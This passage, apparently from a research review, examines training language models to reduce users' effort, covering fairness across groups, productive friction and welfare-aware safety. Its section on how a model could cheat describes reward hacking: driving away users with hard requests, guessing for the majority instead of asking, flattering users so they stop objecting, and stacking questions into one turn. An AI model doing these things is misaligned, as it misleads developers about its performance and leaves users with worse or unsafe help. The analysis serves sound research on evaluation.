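Each quantity is a fraction of a set maximum, so reading counts for up to four times as much as writing. This choice of weights favours some users over others. It may suit someone who listens to replies through a screen reader, but not someone with aphasia who struggles to type a sentence.

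The same model trained without the penalty scored slightly higher on all three kinds of task, for example 82.2 against 79.6 in mathematics, though differences this small could be chance. With the penalty, simulated users sent 14% fewer replies in coding and 22% fewer in writing, but did not send fewer in mathematics. Most of the improvement in scores came from another part of the method, in which the model learned to predict how the user would respond to a draft and revised the draft before showing it. A penalty may therefore not be the best way to save people work, since a model that catches its own mistakes also saves them work.

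In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) found that penalising an agent for every request to the user reduced the user's effort but could also reduce success, because the agent stopped gathering information it needed. They set that penalty to zero and instead penalised agents for turning to the user twice in a row.

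When a model is rewarded only at the end of a conversation, the reward doesn't show which questions helped and which wasted a turn. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) therefore also rewards each question for how much new information it brings in, up to a limit.

### What developers' specifications ask for

Some developers publish the behaviour they aim for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude, and the company uses it in training. According to the document, Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous and should avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

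OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, one version includes a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions "when appropriate". Guidelines are defaults that users and developers can override.

Both companies already ask their models to behave in ways that should save users work. But the rules leave what counts as "genuine ambiguity" or "appropriate" to judgement. A model could follow either rule and still take eight turns to help one person and two to help another. A measure of users' effort would show that difference, so it could help check how well the rules work even if no model were trained on it.

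### When people adapt as well

Supporters of mutual adaptation would object that rewarding models for saving users effort means treating users as if they never learn. Shen and colleagues set out the case for mutual adaptation in a proposal for a three-hour workshop. The proposal reports no experiment and lists how to measure mutual alignment as an open question.

Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, describe a system called BiCA in which an AI agent crosses a grid of 64 squares while seeing only the nine around it. Its partner sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a direction or a number. When both could change how they communicated, they reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts, compared with 70.3% when only the agent adapted.

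The partner in that experiment was a neural network standing in for a person, without a person's other demands on their time or possible reluctance to learn a new code. BiCA also included a component that coached the partner, which the comparison system lacked, so the gain doesn't come from mutual adaptation alone. The result shows that two programs can work out a better code together than one can alone, but it is not evidence that people would benefit or find the code worth learning.

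However, one feature of BiCA would be worth trying with people. Its training penalises the simulated partner for moving too far from its original behaviour. A developer could similarly set a limit on how much a user has to change her habits before a chatbot becomes useful, and treat any change beyond that limit as a fault in the chatbot.

*SPEAR*, a position paper from October 2026, denies that human adaptation is "alignment in itself", and one of its examples shows why a drop in the user's effort can be misleading. An agent books travel for an employee. The company's payment account is unavailable, so she lets the agent use her own card once, planning to claim the money back. The agent proposes the card again on later trips, and she accepts because it is convenient. Each of these bookings takes fewer messages than the first. But she lends her employer money every time and has to file a claim,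 and none of that work appears in the conversation. *SPEAR* proposes that the agent point out that the company account is working again and ask whether to switch back, which adds a question to the conversation.

### Whose effort falls

Even with an accurate measure of effort, the way a developer combines users' scores determines who benefits. Suppose 90 users need two turns to get a usable answer and 10 need eight. The developer can make only one of two updates. The first cuts the majority's turns to 1.5, and the second cuts the minority's to four.

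| | Majority (90 users) | Minority (10 users) | Mean | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 8 | 2.6 | 8 |
| Update for the majority | 1.5 | 8 | 2.15 | 8 |
| Update for the minority | 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 4 |

A developer who compared the updates by their mean would choose the majority's update, and one who used a worst-group measure would choose the minority's. The minority can lose out even if nobody is biased, because the mean depends on the total number of turns saved, and saving 90 people half a turn each (45 turns) beats saving 10 people four turns each (40 turns).

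It also matters whether effort is measured in turns or minutes. If a turn takes the minority just over an eighth longer than it takes everyone else, the update that helps them saves more time in total, so it is better even by the mean. The difference is probably much larger for people who listen to replies through a screen reader, so measuring minutes instead of turns might help them as much as switching to a worst-group measure.

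A worst-group measure, applied strictly, would rank cutting the minority's turns from 8 to 7.9 above halving everyone else's. The average for a group of only ten can also vary a lot by chance. A sensible compromise might be to improve the mean without making any group worse off, and to publish the figures for every group.

People within a group also differ in how much they mind effort. Zhang and colleagues limited AI agents in customer service to between one and three questions per task. This reduced the demand on users' attention by 36 to 73%, while the agents kept 86 to 94% of the task score they achieved with unlimited questions. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user. Someone comparing phone cases may accept a slightly worse result for fewer questions, but someone rebooking a flight to a funeral probably wouldn't. Zhang and colleagues therefore report success and attention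 separately, along with the point at which a user would be indifferent between limited and unlimited questions. A developer who trains with one fixed w applies the same trade-off to every user.

Reporting by group also requires data from real members of each group. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in four countries to complete online shopping tasks, such as returning an order, with a GPT-4o agent. Among the Americans, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American English. The gap remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% and 33.4%), though that group included only 22 speakers of African American English. Differences between countries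 were small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers then compared these people with the simulated users that such tests normally rely on. At each level of difficulty, they measured the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of standard English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. The simulated users were also more polite than the real ones and asked more questions.

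A serious problem with training models to reduce users' effort is that CollabLLM and its successors learn by talking to simulated users. The trained model becomes easy to use for people who resemble the simulated users. Groups who talk differently might gain less, and a test with the same simulated users wouldn't show it. Prompting a simulator to write in dialect is unlikely to be enough, because models imitate dialect and class poorly. Developers would need to pay members of those groups to use the model before and after training.

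### How a model could cheat

Reinforcement learning tends to reinforce whatever behavior raises the score, whether or not the developer intended it. The easiest way to lower measured effort is to have people give up. Suppose one chatbot helps all ten of its users in four turns each. Another helps five users in four turns each, and the other five quit after one. The second averages 2.5 turns per user, compared with four for the first, so it looks less demanding. But its users spent 25 turns on five successes, or five turns per success.

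Counting turns per success fixes this case, but a chatbot can still improve that figure by driving away users with hard requests. Imagine five users with easy requests, who need two turns each, and five with hard ones, who need six. Helping all of them takes 40 turns, or four per success. If the chatbot drives away the five with hard requests after one turn each, it spends 15 turns on five successes, or three per success. Turns per success therefore has to be reported alongside the share of users who succeed.

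The proposed reward counts success directly, which gives some protection against a model that reduces users' effort by driving them away. If success is worth 1 and each turn subtracts w, helping a user in four turns scores 1 − 4w and driving her away after one turn scores −w. Driving her away therefore scores higher only if w is above one third. The penalty in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* never exceeds 0.01, so it creates no such incentive.

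That protection depends on knowing which users succeeded. In a simulation, the developer has the right answer, but real logs often don't include it. A company that assumed users who stopped replying were satisfied would reward its model when people gave up, whatever the value of w.

Guessing is a subtler way to save effort. Suppose a chatbot knows that 95% of the people who ask for a letter to a landlord in a given style live in England. If it receives a reward of 1 for the right letter and a penalty of w for each turn, it earns 0.95 − w on average by guessing and 1 − 2w by asking first, so guessing earns more whenever w is above 0.05. The 5% who get the wrong letter are the people whose circumstances differ from the usual case, and the same may happen to them with every other request in which the chatbot bets on the majority. Sun and colleagues' rule that a wrong guess counts as high effort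 would help if somebody notices that the guess was wrong.

A model could also save users effort by making them less inclined to object. Flattery can make users accept a mediocre draft, and a confident tone can make them stop checking. Either would shorten the conversation and probably raise engagement ratings. A measure based on time would count the hastier checking that Zheng and colleagues observed as an improvement. Some of the workers in Wu and colleagues' study noticed when an assistant was too agreeable, and one complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But that worker knew the document well, unlike a layperson who receives a medical or legal answer they can't judge.

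Experiments give these worries some support. In *Reasoning While Asking* (2026), a model learning to ask questions received part of its reward for efficiency. To raise that part, it cut its work short so aggressively that it became less accurate on complex problems. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models in long conversations with simulated users, using scores from a model of human preferences as the reward. The scores rose throughout training, but performance on a separate test improved at first and then fell. The models also learned to stack several questions in one message. The reward was for preference rather than effort, but the same habit would mislead anyone who measured effort by counting turns, because five questions in one message use only one turn.

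A model can have short conversations without cheating. In the *Collaborative Theory of Mind* experiments, a model trained with the effort penalty but without the method's loop of drafting and revising ended every writing task after a single draft, before the user could comment on it. The untrained model did the same, so the penalty didn't cause this fault, but it didn't correct it either. Ranking the models by turn count alone would have made these two look the most efficient.

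For these reasons, it is safer to measure users' effort when testing a model than to reward the model for reducing it. Training can't teach a model to exploit a measure it doesn't use, although developers who choose between versions by that measure will slowly introduce the same pressure. If they do train on effort, they should keep the penalty small and judge the result with a different measure, preferably by having people complete real tasks and then checking their answers.

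### Effort that improves the result

A penalty on users' effort would be wrong if the effort it removed was doing the user good, even if no model could cheat the penalty. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make decisions about meals and nutrition with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to make their own choice before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong advice than they were when they simply saw it with an explanation.

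The participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a developer who trained on satisfaction would remove those designs. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard about problems more than they helped others. Obstacles that protect people on average may therefore widen the gap between users, as a course in prompting can.

Effort can also matter because it is how people learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand school pupils in Turkey mathematics practice with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hints version by 127%. On a later exam without help, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the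 hints version largely avoided this harm. A reward based only on the practice session would not reflect that loss, which appeared after the conversation ended.

Supporters of an effort target can reply that they never meant to remove this kind of work. A student doesn't learn algebra by telling a chatbot for the third time which textbook she uses. The measure by Zhang and colleagues, which adds a penalty for needless questions, offers a practical way to separate some of the wasted effort from the useful effort. Its AI judge rates a question as valuable only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it, and the user can supply it.

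This works for questions, but not for checking an answer or thinking about what one wants, because there are no such tests for those. *Claude's Constitution* suggests a different criterion, accepting the kinds of reliance on AI that a person would endorse on reflection. This is a good criterion but hard to turn into a score, since a message alone may not show what the person is trying to achieve. The simplest solution may be to ask the person once and remember the answer.

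Developers could meanwhile penalize models only for causing effort that is almost always wasted, such as repeating a fact, restarting a lost conversation or correcting an invented detail. Time spent reading, checking and revising, whose value is disputed, would carry no penalty, and researchers would study it separately. This would also preserve the productive friction that Shao and colleagues found in conversations about debugging and design. Sun and colleagues warn that pursuing efficiency too far may reduce people's control or make them rely on an agent too much. A narrower penalty would reduce that risk but not remove it, because an efficient assistant still gives people fewer reasons to stop and think.

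### Whether the answer was safe for that person

The success half of the formula also varies from user to user. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) tested this with advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in those fields invented users whose circumstances, such as debt, illness or isolation, made them more or less vulnerable to bad advice. An AI judge then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, either with or without the user's profile.

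When the judge saw the user's profile, ratings of the same answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable users, but stayed the same or rose slightly for the least vulnerable. This was true for all three models and both kinds of advice.

In one example, the question was how to get in shape for a big event, and the answer recommended a moderate calorie deficit and regular exercise. That advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. Both would have received a complete, polite answer in a single turn, so both conversations would get a perfect score on a measure of user effort.

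Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users, such as the teenager with anorexia, could get safer answers by saying more about themselves. They added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. The safety score for the most vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below what a judge who hadn't seen the user's profile would have given. Ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention nearly the same facts that professionals thought most relevant. On health questions, an average of 4.5 of the top five matched. This is more encouraging than the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, in which people left out important symptoms. But the people in Kempermann's study ranked 14 kinds of information that the researchers showed them, which is easier than thinking of the right one unprompted.

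Kempermann and colleagues call their study exploratory, and no experts checked the AI judge's ratings. The judge may also have been too strict, because it had information about the user that the model could not access. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but its direction is plausible.

Training a model to reduce users' effort becomes dangerous when it penalizes questions and relies on a judge who pictures an average user. Asking the teenager whether any health condition might affect the plan would add one turn. The judge would see no improvement in the answer to justify the extra turn, so training would teach the model not to ask.
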